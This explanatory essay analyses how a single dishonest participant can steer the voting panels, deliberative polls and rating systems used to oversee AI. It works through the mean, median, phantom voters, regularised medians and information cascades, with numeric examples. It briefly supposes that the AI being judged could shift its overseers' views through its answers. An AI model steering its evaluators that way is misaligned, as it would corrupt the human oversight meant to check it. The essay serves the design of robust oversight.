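# Can one strategic participant steer live collective human judgment used to oversee AI?

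## What is live collective judgment, and how is it used to oversee AI?

Companies, governments and researchers often ask groups of people to judge artificial intelligence (AI) systems. A group may decide whether a model is safe enough to release, which of several answers is best, or what rules a chatbot should follow. An overseer is anyone whose judgment counts towards such a decision, whether on a company's safety panel or in a public survey. An aggregation rule, such as a mean, a median or a majority vote, combines the overseers' judgments into one result.

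In live collective judgment, overseers can see or answer one another before the result becomes final. They may talk, or they may watch a running total, which is the provisional result displayed while voting is still open. In a sealed vote, which is the simplest arrangement, every overseer writes down a judgment without knowing what the others have written, and the organiser opens all the ballots together. Live judgment lets an overseer who has noticed a dangerous behaviour tell the rest. It also gives an opening to a strategic participant, a person or AI that takes part to obtain a particular result and will misreport or mistime its input to get it. Such a participant can try to influence the other overseers' votes as well as casting its own, which it could not do in a sealed vote.

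### Four forms

The simplest form of live collective judgment is live voting. Examples are a committee whose members vote aloud in turn before approving a release, and an online audience that can see the running count while voting is open. Community Notes, the system through which users of the social network X rate one another's corrections to posts, is similar, but rating never closes.

In a deliberative poll, organisers poll a random sample of a population, brief it with vetted materials, let it talk in small groups and put questions to experts, and then poll it again. The political scientist James Fishkin introduced the method in the 1990s to estimate what a public would think if it had good conditions for thinking. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) describes the online platform at Stanford University that now hosts many of these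 polls, in video rooms of about 8 to 15 people. Nobody asks the participants to agree. The guidelines for human moderators rule out a show of hands, and the platform allows only anonymous polls on procedural matters. A strategic participant can therefore argue in the live discussion but has no running total to exploit, because the vote is close to sealed.

In collective labelling, people called labellers rate or compare AI outputs, and developers use the ratings to train or test a model. Preference tuning trains the model to produce outputs like the ones labellers preferred, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is one version of it. Labellers who work alone don't see each other's choices. The work becomes live when they can see or discuss each other's labels, or when early ratings change the model that later labellers rate.

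In interactive consensus tools, participants write short statements, vote on other people's statements, and can contribute again after reading what others wrote. The software then shows where people agree. *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (Goldberg, Acosta-Navas et al., 2024) calls these tools collective dialogue systems and includes Polis, Remesh and All Our Ideas among them. Some tools look for agreement by bridging, which means scoring an item by the support it gets from people who usually disagree with each other, instead of by total support. Newer systems such as Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine use a language model to draft the common statement.

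### What the companies asked, and what they did with the answers

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes a growing consensus that developers should not be the only ones deciding how language models behave. Its experiment is still the most direct attempt to act on that view. In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked about 1,000 American adults to help write a "constitution", a list of principles for training a model. According to Anthropic's account for general readers, also titled *Collective Constitutional AI*, participants on Polis submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 34 each. The organisers kept the statements that passed a threshold of agreement within both of the opinion groups Polis had found, and rewrote them as training principles. They then trained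 one small model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias on a standard test and was otherwise about as capable and helpful.

None of this bound Anthropic. The two models were for research, although the company later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution of its Claude 3 models. Anthropic wrote the constitution it published in January 2026, which it calls the "final authority" on how Claude should behave. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a legal critique, interprets that document as leaving the decisions to Anthropic.

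OpenAI ran a more international exercise on its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts, ranked four possible answers to each and gave reasons. A reasoning model ranked the same answers by applying the Spec, and participants agreed with it roughly 80% of the time. OpenAI's researchers turned the disagreements into proposed amendments, some drafted by people and some by a model, and sent them to internal review. The company adopted some, deferred others and set the rest aside for reasons of principle or feasibility. Participants ranked the answers individually, so the exercise was not live, and their input was advisory. A dishonest participant would have supplied about a thousandth of the data and had no way to influence the others.

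Meta's Community Forums are live deliberative polls that the company has run with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. Four have dealt with AI. The figures below come from Meta's own list and its *2025 Community Forum on Wearables*.

| Held | Subject | Countries | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Principles for generative AI | Brazil, Germany, Spain, United States | 1,545 |
| October 2024 | AI agents and their users | India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Turkey | 887 |
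| November 2025 | AI agents, with other companies | India, United States | 503 |
| November 2025 | AI wearables such as smart glasses | India, United States | 550 |

These forums are also advisory. Meta wrote in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024) that the first was meant to "complement" what it hears from experts and other stakeholders, and it now says that the findings inform its decisions. The clearest effect it cites came from an earlier forum on harassment in virtual worlds, after which it gave creators a tool for automatic speech detection. Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft joined Meta in sponsoring the November 2025 forum on AI agents. In Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, the organisers announced a successor for 2026 with more companies and a broader agenda.

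Public bodies have begun to do the same. In Snohomish County, Washington, 40 randomly selected residents spent three weekends discussing how their local government should use AI, and approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations, according to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*, the notice for a November 2026 event about the assembly. These recommendations are also advisory. The Collective Intelligence Project planned to turn its Global Dialogues, a series of international consultations on AI, into a standing programme in 2026. Its *Democracy and AI* lists Meta, Cohere and the British and American AI safety institutes among the organisations that used the results, in part to decide what to evaluate.

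So a strategic participant who captured one of these exercises would still have to get the result past a company's or a county's review. That review is real protection, but it depends on reviewers noticing that something is wrong, and a skewed result can look exactly like an unexpected public opinion. The protection may also not last. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026), co-written with Audrey Tang, argued that a citizens' assembly, representative of humanity and independent of both laboratories and governments, could help slow the development of the most powerful systems. A strategic participant would have far more reason to capture that assembly than a forum on smart glasses. Preference tuning already has less of this protection, since ratings can enter training in bulk without anyone reviewing each one.

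### Where a strategic participant can act

Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute classifies ways of corrupting such processes in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (2024), which covers AI systems that take their values from some combination of the values people hold. Any such system must settle whose values count (standing), how to find out what those values are (measurement), and how to combine them (aggregation). Whoever designs the process can manipulate any of these, by giving standing only to allies, asking loaded questions, or drawing the equivalent of gerrymandered districts. Standing and measurement can also be attacked once the process is running, and Baum's examples are killing rivals and forcibly assimilating them. Baum lists no attacks on aggregation at that stage because he treats any interference with the counting as a change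 to the design.

For live judgment, the most useful distinction falls within Baum's "measurement" category. A participant can misreport its own view, as in Baum's example of a voter whose favourite has no chance and who therefore votes for the better of the two front-runners. A participant can also change what other people think, so that they sincerely report something different. An aggregation rule that gives nobody a reason to lie about their own view does not defend against the second method, because the persuaded overseers are telling the truth.

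Baum uses "manipulation" very broadly, to cover any action that shifts the aggregate in the actor's favour. This includes honest argument, which Baum regards as a healthy part of democracy. The definition of a strategic participant used here is narrower and requires dishonesty. An overseer who believes a model is dangerous and persuades four colleagues has influenced the result but is not strategic in this sense, while one who makes the same speech believing the model is safe is strategic. Observers may be unable to tell the two apart, which is much of the reason live judgment is hard to defend against strategic participants.

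There are five positions from which a strategic participant can work.

A voter can misreport their judgment on a ballot. Live voting also lets them choose when to cast it, which matters if others are watching the running total.

The *speaker* tries to change other participants' views. A speaker's influence depends more on the size of the room than on the size of the sample. Meta's forums put 8 to 10 people in a room, so one participant out of 500 may supply a tenth or more of the conversation their group hears. A speaker can also influence others without being counted in the results. Gelauff and colleagues record 1,602 people assigned to rooms for the October 2023 forum, but the published sample has 1,545. Published samples tend to be smaller because they include only people who completed the surveys both before and after the forum, and some of those left out may have spoken.

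The *facilitator* is the person or AI that runs a discussion, orders its topics or summarises it. This role is the closest to Baum's design stage, and even an honest facilitator has a lot of discretion. In the Anthropic exercise, the Collective Intelligence Project did all the moderation, which left 275 statements. The organisers removed hateful and nonsensical statements, along with some they judged irrelevant or technically infeasible, and acknowledged that reasonable people could disagree with particular decisions. Baum points out that a designer choosing among several ethically defensible options can pick one for an indefensible reason. On the Stanford platform, the facilitator is largely software. It keeps a queue of speakers, limits how long they can talk and privately prompts quiet participants, sometimes suggesting an argument that the group has neglected.

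The *operator of false accounts* runs several identities that the system counts as separate people. Computer scientists call these identities Sybils. In Baum's terms, this is an attack on standing. Baum foresees an extreme version in which, if AI systems ever had standing, someone could swamp a vote by copying software onto more machines.

The last position is that of the *AI being judged*. It normally has no vote, and it has no obvious place in Baum's taxonomy, where AI is mostly the recipient of society's values. But overseers base their judgment on its answers, so it can change their views without entering the discussion. It could also hold one of the other positions, for instance if a developer used the same model to summarise what its overseers had said.

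*Position* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) argues for large-scale AI-assisted deliberation, with the design requirement that no individual, bot or elite group should dominate. Checking whether a system meets that requirement requires a measure of how much influence a participant had.

### Steering, and a panel of nine

Steering is the difference between the result with a strategic participant and the result had that participant been honest:

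steering = result (participant strategic) − result (participant honest)

The baseline for measuring a strategic participant's influence is the same person behaving honestly, rather than the panel without that person. An honest ninth member also changes the panel's judgment, which is the purpose of including them.

Measuring how far one participant steered a result requires an estimate of what the result would have been if that person had acted honestly. For a sealed vote, this is easy if the person's honest view is known: replace the false ballot and count again. A recount fails for live judgment because the other ballots might have been different too. Researchers can instead compare many similar groups, assigned at random, that differ only in how one member behaves. Deliberative polls already use a version of this logic. In its report on AI wearables, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy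 Lab (2026) compared participants with a control group to isolate the opinion change that the event produced. However, that comparison measures the combined effect of the briefing, the experts and the conversation, so it cannot isolate one person's share. A Finnish experiment that Gelauff and colleagues describe comes closer. Researchers randomly assigned people to discuss in person with a human moderator, by video with a human moderator, or on the Stanford platform without one, and found similar shifts of opinion in all three. Randomly assigning groups an honest or a dishonest participant, instead of a type of moderation, would measure steering directly.

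In an invented example, nine overseers score a model's risk from 0 (harmless) to 10 (catastrophic), and the company blocks deployment if the group score is 7 or more. Unlike the public programmes above, this panel's decision is binding. The aggregation rule is the mean. If the honest scores are 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8 and 9, they total 64, so the group score is 7.1 and the company blocks the model.

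Now suppose one of the overseers who privately thinks the risk is 8 wants the model released and reports 0. If the vote is sealed, the other eight scores stay the same, so the total falls to 56 and the group score to 6.2. Steering is about −0.9 points, enough to release the model. But steering the score does not always change the decision. If the honest mean had been 8.5, the same false report would have left the model blocked.

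If the vote is live, the others can see the 0 and may wonder what their colleague knows. If two of them each lower their score by one point, the total falls to 54, the group score falls to 6.0, and steering grows to about −1.1. The false ballot accounts for 0.9 of that, and the other 0.2 comes from the two overseers honestly reporting their changed beliefs.

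## How far can one person move a secret vote?

How far a false ballot moves a sealed vote depends on the aggregation rule and the other votes. A second invented panel uses the same scale from 0 to 10 and the same rule that a group score of 7 or more blocks deployment. Eight overseers report 6, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8 and 9. The ninth believes the risk is 5 and wants the group score to be as close to 5 as possible. If she reports 5, the mean is 7.22 and the company blocks the model. If she reports 0, the mean is 6.67 and the company releases it.

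Under the mean, steering is the size of the lie divided by the number of voters, which here is −5/9, or about −0.56. One voter can move the mean by at most 1.11 points on a panel of nine and 0.01 points in a survey of 1,000. These limits exist because the scale has a minimum and a maximum. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2021) points out that when reports are unbounded, as in much of machine learning, a single participant can move the average to any value.

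Even a small influence can be worth using. Any overseer who expects the group score to come out too high can bring it closer to her own view by reporting a lower score than she believes is right. *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?* (2025), a study of public budgeting, describes this as a strong incentive to report false preferences. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems* (Puppe and Rollmann, 2021), participants voted on how to divide a fixed budget among projects. Theory predicted extreme votes when the votes were averaged, and participants behaved as predicted when the best strategy was easy to identify.

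If everyone exaggerates, much of the distortion cancels out. In the panel above, the overseers who believe 8 or 9 would report 10, those who believe 5 or 6 would report 0, and the three who believe 7 would adjust their reports until the mean was exactly 7. No overseer could then get a better result by changing only their own report, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. Rollmann's *Voting over Resource Allocation* reports that on a single scale the mean has a unique equilibrium, and that no other result would suit everyone better. But when one overseer exaggerates and the other eight report honestly, there is no opposing exaggeration to offset the distortion.

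### What the median changes

The median is the middle score when all nine are sorted. Whether the ninth overseer reports 5 or 0, her score is the lowest and the median is 7, so the company blocks the model and steering is zero. She could change the median only by reporting more than 7, which would raise it.

The same reasoning applies to the other overseers. One whose score is above or below the median cannot pull it toward her score by reporting a more extreme one, and one whose score is the median already has the result she wants. Economists call a rule strategyproof when no participant can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do. According to the survey *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022), any rule that always picks the score at a fixed rank, such as the lowest, is also strategyproof.

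With an even number of voters, the usual convention is to take the midpoint between the two middle scores, but El-Mhamdi and colleagues show that this brings back the incentive to lie. If two overseers believe the right scores are 4 and 8, honest reports give a result of 6. The overseer who believes 4 is right can get that result by reporting 0 while the other reports honestly. Always taking the lower of the two middle scores avoids the problem.

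The median's main weakness appears when the panel splits. Suppose four overseers report 2 and four report 9. The ninth overseer can then set the result anywhere from 2 to 9, because any score she reports in that range is the middle one. If she wants 5, she can get it by reporting 5. She has no reason to lie, so the rule is still strategyproof, but she alone decides whether the company releases the model. Under the mean, she could move the result only between 4.89 and 6.

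Strategyproofness also protects an oversight panel less than it may seem to. It means that an overseer has no reason to misstate the result she wants, but the company asked her to report the risk she believes in. Suppose the ninth overseer believes the risk is 8 but wants the model released because she owns shares in the company. On the split panel, if she honestly reports 8, the median is 8 and the model is blocked. If she reports 0, the median is 2 and the model is released, so steering is −6.

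A panel that approves or blocks by comparing its median report with a threshold is in effect holding a majority vote. With nine overseers and a threshold of 7, the median reaches the threshold exactly when at least five report 7 or more, so one overseer can change the decision only if the other eight split four against four. In *Robust Voting under Uncertainty*, Nakada, Nitzan and Ui (2025) look for two-option voting rules under which, whatever the pattern of preferences, at least one voter agrees with the outcome more than half the time. Only majority rules without ties qualify, including ones that give some voters more weight. Under these rules, voting honestly is never worse for a voter than voting dishonestly.

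### Three or more options

Suppose three overseers choose between releasing a model, releasing it with restrictions, and blocking it. Each votes for one option, and a tie goes to whichever option comes first in that list. One overseer votes for release and another for restrictions. The third wants to block the model but prefers restrictions to a full release. If she votes honestly, all three options tie and the model is released without restrictions, but if she votes for restrictions, they win two to one. *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, by Conitzer and Walsh, gives the same example with unnamed candidates.

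Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and the economist Mark Satterthwaite, working independently in 1975, proved what is now called the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. It applies to every voting rule that picks a single winner without using chance, provided that at least three options can win and voters may rank the options in any order. Every such rule is either dictatorial, meaning that one fixed voter always gets her favourite, or manipulable, meaning that for some set of ballots somebody gains by lying. Gibbard derived this from a more general theorem about games, which also applies when people give scores instead of rankings.

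A later proof is short enough to sketch for two voters, Ana and Ben. Ben's menu is the list of options he could make win by changing his ballot while Ana's stays fixed. If the rule is strategyproof, an honest ballot must get Ben the option he likes best on his menu, since otherwise he would lie to get it. The same holds for Ana and her menu. It follows that an option they both rank first must win, and that Ana's favourite is always on Ben's menu. A further step shows that Ben's menu depends only on which option Ana ranks first.

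Now suppose Ana's favourite is x, and Ben's menu contains x and y but not z. Voters may hold any ranking, so suppose Ana ranks the options x, z, y and Ben ranks them z, y, x. Ben cannot get z, so y wins. But if Ana pretended that z was her favourite, both ballots would put z first and z would win. She prefers z to y, so she would gain by lying, and the rule is not strategyproof. Ben's menu must therefore contain either Ana's favourite alone, in which case Ana dictates the result, or every option, in which case Ben does. A similar argument rules out switching between the two, and the proof extends to more voters one at a time.

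Adding chance to a voting rule helps only a little. Gibbard showed in 1977 that any strategyproof rule that uses chance must be a lottery over very simple rules. Under each of these simple rules, either one voter decides or only two options can win. Conitzer and Walsh consider some of these lotteries not entirely unreasonable, such as drawing one ballot at random and following it. On a panel of nine, that would give a strategic participant a one-in-nine chance of deciding the outcome.

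The theorem shows only that some sets of ballots reward lying, and these may be rare. Conitzer and Walsh report a result for a very large class of rules, under some assumptions about how votes are distributed. As the electorate grows, a colluding group that grows more slowly than the square root of the number of voters almost never has the power to change a randomly drawn election, while one that grows faster almost always does. The square root of 1,000 is about 32, which suggests that a lone liar in a survey of that size would usually achieve nothing. A panel of nine is far too small for this reassurance to apply, and real opinions are more structured than random draws.

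Researchers have also hoped that useful lies would be too hard to compute. For some voting rules, finding one is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly. Conitzer and Walsh caution that NP-hardness describes the worst cases, and in experiments fairly simple programs often found a successful lie even with hundreds of candidates. In a sealed vote, not knowing the other ballots is probably a bigger obstacle, but it does little to protect the mean, because the ninth overseer needs to know only that the group score will probably be above 5.

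### Opinions along a line

The theorem does not rule out the median here because it assumes that voters may rank the results in any order, and these voters do not hold every possible ranking. On a risk scale, we can reasonably assume that each overseer has a favourite result and likes other results less the further they lie from it on either side. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. If y lies between x and z on the scale in the proof above, Ana, whose favourite is x, cannot prefer z to y, because z is further away in the same direction. The contradiction no longer arises, and a strategyproof rule without a dictator becomes possible. The three release options in the earlier example also form a line, from release through restrictions to a block. The median of the three honest votes is restrictions, which the overseer in that example could get only by lying if the median were not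 used.

In 1980 the economist Hervé Moulin worked out which rules have this property. Nakada and Yoshimura (2026), in *Peak-Robust Voting Rules*, restate the result. Suppose a rule must treat all voters alike and never choose an option when everyone prefers some other one. With single-peaked preferences, such a rule is strategyproof if and only if it has the form

result = median(p₁, …, pₙ, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

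where the p's are the favourites that the n voters report and the x's are n − 1 numbers fixed in advance. Economists call these fixed numbers phantom voters. A panel of nine has eight phantoms. If the designer puts four at 0 and four at 10, they cancel and leave the ordinary median. With two at 0 and six at 10, the result is the third-highest score, so any three overseers can block a model by reporting 7 or more. With all eight at 10, one overseer can block it alone. A company can therefore choose how much agreement a release requires without giving anyone a reason to misstate the result they want. The price of a cautious choice is that a strategic participant can more easily block a model that everyone else considers safe.

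*Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* explains that these rules resist lying by groups as well as by individuals. But strategyproofness does not guarantee that people will vote honestly. Suppose all nine overseers prefer 8, but each expects the others to report 2 and does the same. None of them can change the median alone. Rollmann notes that the median has many equilibria besides the honest one, including some that are worse for everybody.

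Spacing the phantoms evenly, at 1.11, 2.22 and so on up to 8.89, solves much of the problem with the split panel because they then fill the gap between the overseers who report 2 and those who report 9. *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (2021) finds that this version gives the highest expected welfare of any strategyproof rule under certain assumptions, including that voters' favourites are equally likely to fall anywhere on the scale. The table gives the range of group scores the ninth overseer can produce.

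| Scores of the other eight | Mean | Ordinary median | Median with evenly spaced phantoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8, 9 | 6.67 to 7.78 | 7 to 8 | 7 only |
| 2, 2, 2, 2, 9, 9, 9, 9 | 4.89 to 6 | 2 to 9 | 4.44 to 5.56 |

With even spacing, one voter out of nine can move the result by at most a ninth of the scale, the same limit as for the mean. But even spacing protects less well against groups. If five overseers report 8 and four report 0, the ordinary median is 8, while the evenly spaced version gives 5.56. Four strategic participants could then release a model that the ordinary median would have blocked.

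### Questions with several dimensions

Single-peaked preferences are plausible for a single risk score but less so for many other questions about AI. Even when the options can be ordered from no release to full release, an overseer might rank a limited release to paying customers last, below both no release and a full release that would let outside researchers inspect the model. Organisers cannot fix this by rejecting ballots that are not single-peaked because, as Conitzer and Walsh observe, that would just force such voters to misreport their preferences.

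Overseers may also score a model on several scales, such as its usefulness to hackers and to people building biological weapons. Taking the median on each scale works if the scales are independent, according to *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals* (2019), but fails when the numbers must add up to a fixed total. Suppose three overseers divide 100 hours of safety testing among three risks, and each gives all 100 hours to a different risk. The median for every risk is zero, so no testing takes place. When the medians are not all zero, organisers can adjust them to reach the right total. Theory predicted frequent honest voting under one rule of this kind, but Puppe and Rollmann got mixed results when they tested it.

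Independence can also fail because of what overseers want. An overseer might accept a more capable model only if its safeguards were stricter, so her preferred result on one scale depends on the result on the other. For a standard family of preferences, economists have proved that if such interactions are possible, however slight, every strategyproof rule that respects unanimous wishes is dictatorial. How people weigh several dimensions is an empirical question. Many papers on budgeting assume that people judge a budget by its distance from their ideal one, but they measure distance differently. *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?* investigated which assumptions match people's choices.

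El-Mhamdi and colleagues examined the geometric median, which treats each voter's scores as a point in space and picks the location with the smallest total distance to all the points. Every voter pulls on the result equally hard, however far away they are, so no minority can drag it arbitrarily far, even by colluding. But the geometric median is not strategyproof. In their simplest example, with three voters, honesty leaves a voter about 1.15 times as far from her ideal as lying would, and other arrangements can make that ratio arbitrarily large.

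Very large gains are possible only when the liar's ideal is in a precise spot, so the researchers expect strong incentives to be uncommon. They also prove a ceiling on the gain when there are many voters whose reports come independently from the same smooth distribution. The ceiling is higher if voters care most about the dimensions on which opinion is most polarised. The researchers worry most that lying will encourage more lying. The best lie usually moves a report towards the main line of disagreement, which strengthens the next voter's incentive to do the same, and eventually no other dimension may affect the result. Developers face the same problem when they combine labellers' preferences in preference tuning.

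### Limiting the damage

Strategyproofness removes the incentive to misreport, but it doesn't protect against an overseer who is malicious, confused or paid to want a particular result. Bounded influence is a separate protection that limits how far any one ballot can move the result, whatever the voter's reasons. The median is strategyproof, yet in the split panel one ballot could move it by seven points.

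Statisticians nevertheless call the median robust, because extreme values barely affect it. Nakada and Yoshimura apply this idea to voting rules through two conditions. "Tail invariance" requires that the result stay the same when only the highest and lowest reports change. "Peak-robustness" covers cases where organisers know each voter's favourite but not how she ranks the other options. It requires that a rule not choose one option and leave out another that a majority might prefer to it, given the reported favourites. With an odd number of voters and single-peaked preferences, the median is the only rule that meets both conditions and never chooses an option when everyone prefers another. The proof assumes nothing about strategic behaviour, and they show that neither their kind of robustness nor strategyproofness implies the other.

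Tail invariance explains why the ninth overseer's lie failed in the first panel, where her score was the lowest whether she reported 5 or 0. It does not protect the split panel, where changing the ninth report from 9 to 2 leaves the lowest and highest scores unchanged but moves the middle score from 9 to 2.

*Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024) defines the protection that is missing there. A voting rule is L-Lipschitz resilient if removing any one voter's ballot changes each score by at most L, whatever the ballots contain. Ten malicious voters can therefore move a score by at most 10 × L. This definition measures the effect of voting rather than not voting, but steering means casting a dishonest ballot instead of an honest one. Either ballot gives a score within L of the score without that voter, so one voter can steer a score by at most 2L.

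The researchers were thinking of websites with far more items than honest users can rate. Some items will have no honest ratings, so a single malicious rating will be both the mean and the median. Even with many voters, neither the mean nor the median is Lipschitz resilient for any L if scores have no limits. One voter can move the mean to any value. For the median, the proof splits the electorate evenly between scores of 0 and 2L. One more voter can then move the result from 0 to 2L, however large the electorate is. On a scale from 0 to 10, no result can move by more than 10 points, so the important question is how small L can be.

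Their solution is the regularised median. The group score is the number z that makes the following total as small as possible:

z²/(2L) + the sum of the distances between z and each voter's score

Without the term z²/(2L), this gives the ordinary median, since the middle score has the smallest total distance to the others. The added term pulls the result toward 0, the default for an item nobody has rated. Each voter pulls on the result with a force of 1, and the added term pulls back with a force of z/L, so one extra voter can move the result by at most L. With L set to 0.1, a lone voter who reports 10 produces a score of 0.1, and it takes 50 voters who agree on 5 to produce a score of 5.

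That setting would be useless for a panel of nine, because the group score would be only 0.9 even if all nine reported 9. L must be at least 1 for the panel to reach 9, and one overseer could then move the score by up to a full point. If the default is 0 and 0 means harmless, a model that nobody has examined gets the best possible score. A cautious company could set the default to 10 instead. With L set to 1, whoever chooses the default decides the split panel's score, which is 9 with a default of 10 and 2 with a default of 0, whatever the ninth overseer reports.

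Limiting each voter's influence more tightly also means that a group needs more ratings to get the right answer. Allouah and colleagues built the regularised median into Mehestan, a system that also corrects for people who use the scale differently. They prove that Mehestan recovers the scores that all voters agree on once each item has enough ratings, and the number their proof requires is proportional to 1/L. For four items with true scores of −2, −1, 1 and 2 and an L of 0.1, their formula gives 1,280 ratings per item. Halving each person's influence would double that. It is not known whether a better method could avoid this trade-off.

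In the researchers' simulations with 150 voters and 300 items, setting L to 0.1 reduced accuracy slightly when all voters were honest. When they added malicious voters, the system performed much better with that limit than without it. But these voters all submitted the same random scores, so the test did not measure what someone with a particular target could achieve. The researchers also left open whether Mehestan is strategyproof.

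*Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2022) describes a version in public use. Since September 2023 it has produced the scores on Tournesol, a website where people compare YouTube videos by how widely they would recommend them. More than 10,000 users have made over 190,000 comparisons of over 35,000 videos. Each comparison involves two videos, so an average video appears in only about 11, and under an ordinary median one determined user could greatly affect its score. Tournesol sets the limit L to 0.1. It also aims for a score about a fifth of the way up from the lowest, rather than the median, to favour videos that few people dislike. Bridging has a similar aim. In simulations, a larger L made the scores more accurate when most users were trustworthy. The limit applies to each fully trusted account, so a person who controlled ten could move a score ten times as far.

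## What happens when people see the votes already cast?

Overseers who can see votes as they are cast have good reason to consider them, because a colleague's vote is evidence of what she knows. Herding means moving one's judgment towards the judgments already visible. An information cascade is a run of choices in which each person rationally follows earlier choices and ignores their own private evidence.

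### How a cascade forms

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) sets out the standard model. People choose between two options, one at a time. Each person has private evidence that is more likely to be right than wrong, and can see earlier people's choices but not the evidence behind them.

Suppose a panel of overseers votes aloud, in turn, on whether to block or release an AI model. The model is dangerous and should be blocked, but before running any tests, the overseers think either answer is equally likely to be right. Each overseer then privately runs a test that gives the right answer 70% of the time, with errors independent of the other tests.

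Dana votes first, and her only evidence is her own test, so her vote reveals its result. Eli votes second. If his test agrees with Dana's vote, he votes the same way. If it disagrees, his evidence is evenly balanced, and in this example he follows his own test. Either way, his vote reveals his result too.

Now suppose Dana and Eli both vote for release, but Farah's test indicates danger. She has two results in favour of release and one against, all equally reliable, so she should vote for release. She would have done the same if her test had indicated safety, so later overseers learn nothing about her test from her vote. The next overseer is therefore in the same position and also votes for release whatever their own test indicates, as does everyone afterwards. Even a panel of a thousand would be acting on only two tests. If Dana and Eli had disagreed, their votes would have cancelled out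 and Farah would have followed her own test, as Dana did.

A cascade therefore starts as soon as one option is two votes ahead. Each pair of votes has three possible outcomes:

- Both tests are right (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49), and a correct cascade starts.
- Both tests are wrong (0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09), and a wrong cascade starts.
- The tests disagree (2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42), and the panel starts again.

Disagreement only postpones the outcome, so the chance of ending in a wrong cascade is

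0.09 / (0.49 + 0.09) = 0.155, or about 16%.

This is better than the 30% error rate of one overseer working alone. But if the overseers had shown one another their test results, a large panel would almost never have been wrong. In the 1992 paper's own example, a person with balanced evidence tosses a coin, and the chance of a wrong cascade is then 25% by the paper's formula. Eli sometimes copies Dana because of the coin toss, and Farah cannot tell this from real agreement.

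### What one false vote does

Suppose Dana wants the model released and votes that way whatever her test showed, while the others assume she is honest. There is a 0.3 chance that Eli's test is also wrong, in which case his vote starts a wrong cascade. Otherwise he votes to block, the two votes cancel out, and the panel starts again with its usual 0.155 chance of going wrong. The total is

0.3 + (0.7 × 0.155) = 0.41.

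One false vote raised the chance of a wrong cascade from 16% to 41%, even though everyone after Dana reasoned correctly from what they saw. Steering, measured here as the change in probability, is therefore about 25 percentage points.

A sealed majority vote is harder for one participant to steer than an open one. With nine honest overseers, a sealed vote gives the wrong result if at least five tests are wrong, which happens 9.9% of the time. If one overseer always votes for release, four wrong tests among the other eight are enough, and the error rate rises by 9.5 percentage points to 19.4%. When the same nine people vote aloud in turn, that overseer raises the error rate by 25.6 points, from 16.0% to 41.6%.

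Suspicion of Dana helps surprisingly little. Suppose the others know that she may be lying but still count her vote as very slight evidence for release. If Eli also votes for release and Farah's test indicates danger, her test only cancels out his vote, so Dana's vote decides hers, however little it weighs. If Eli votes to block and Farah's test wrongly indicates safety, their results cancel out and the next voter is in the same position Eli was. The chance of a wrong cascade is then 0.3 / (1 − 0.7 × 0.3), or 38%. It returns to 16% only if the others ignore Dana's vote entirely. The calculation assumes that every test is equally reliable; an overseer with much stronger evidence than her colleagues could still vote against them.

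A false vote has less effect when it is cast later, because a cascade has probably already started. The table uses the 1992 model's assumption that a vote against an established cascade does not change later voters' beliefs.

| Position of the false vote | Chance of a wrong cascade | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| 1st or 2nd | 41% | 25 points |
| 3rd or 4th | 26% | 11 points |
| 5th or 6th | 20% | 4 points |
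| 7th or 8th | 17% | 2 points |

Steering shrinks to 42% of its previous value with each pair of votes, because each pair has a 42% chance of leaving the question open. The last voter on a panel has the advantage of seeing whether her ballot will decide the result, but she has nobody left to influence.

### What makes cascades weaker

Because cascades form on little evidence, public evidence no stronger than one person's private evidence can break them, as *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) shows in its survey of research since the original paper. After two votes for release, a single published test indicating danger would give the next overseer a reason to consider her own test result instead of just following the earlier votes. An honest overseer who suspects a wrong cascade can therefore do more to break it by showing her evidence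 than by casting a dissenting vote.

The order of voting also matters. If everyone believes the first voter's evidence is even slightly better than their own, the second voter follows her, and so does everyone else. According to the survey, judges in the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, voted in reverse order of seniority, and some courts, including those of the US Navy, still use a similar order. Voting in this order keeps a panel from deferring to its most respected member, but it doesn't protect the panel from a strategic participant who is junior.

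Finer answer scales usually help, because a score reveals more about a person's evidence than a yes or no. In one exception from the survey, people try to get as close as possible to a true value of 0 or 1, with large errors counting disproportionately, and their evidence is right 70% of the time. If the only choices are 0, ½ and 1, the first person chooses ½ whatever her evidence, and everyone copies her. The typical error is then 0.5, compared with less than 0.2 when there are five choices. Similarly, if an oversight panel adds "release with restrictions" as its only middle option, everyone could choose it and nobody would learn what the others had found.

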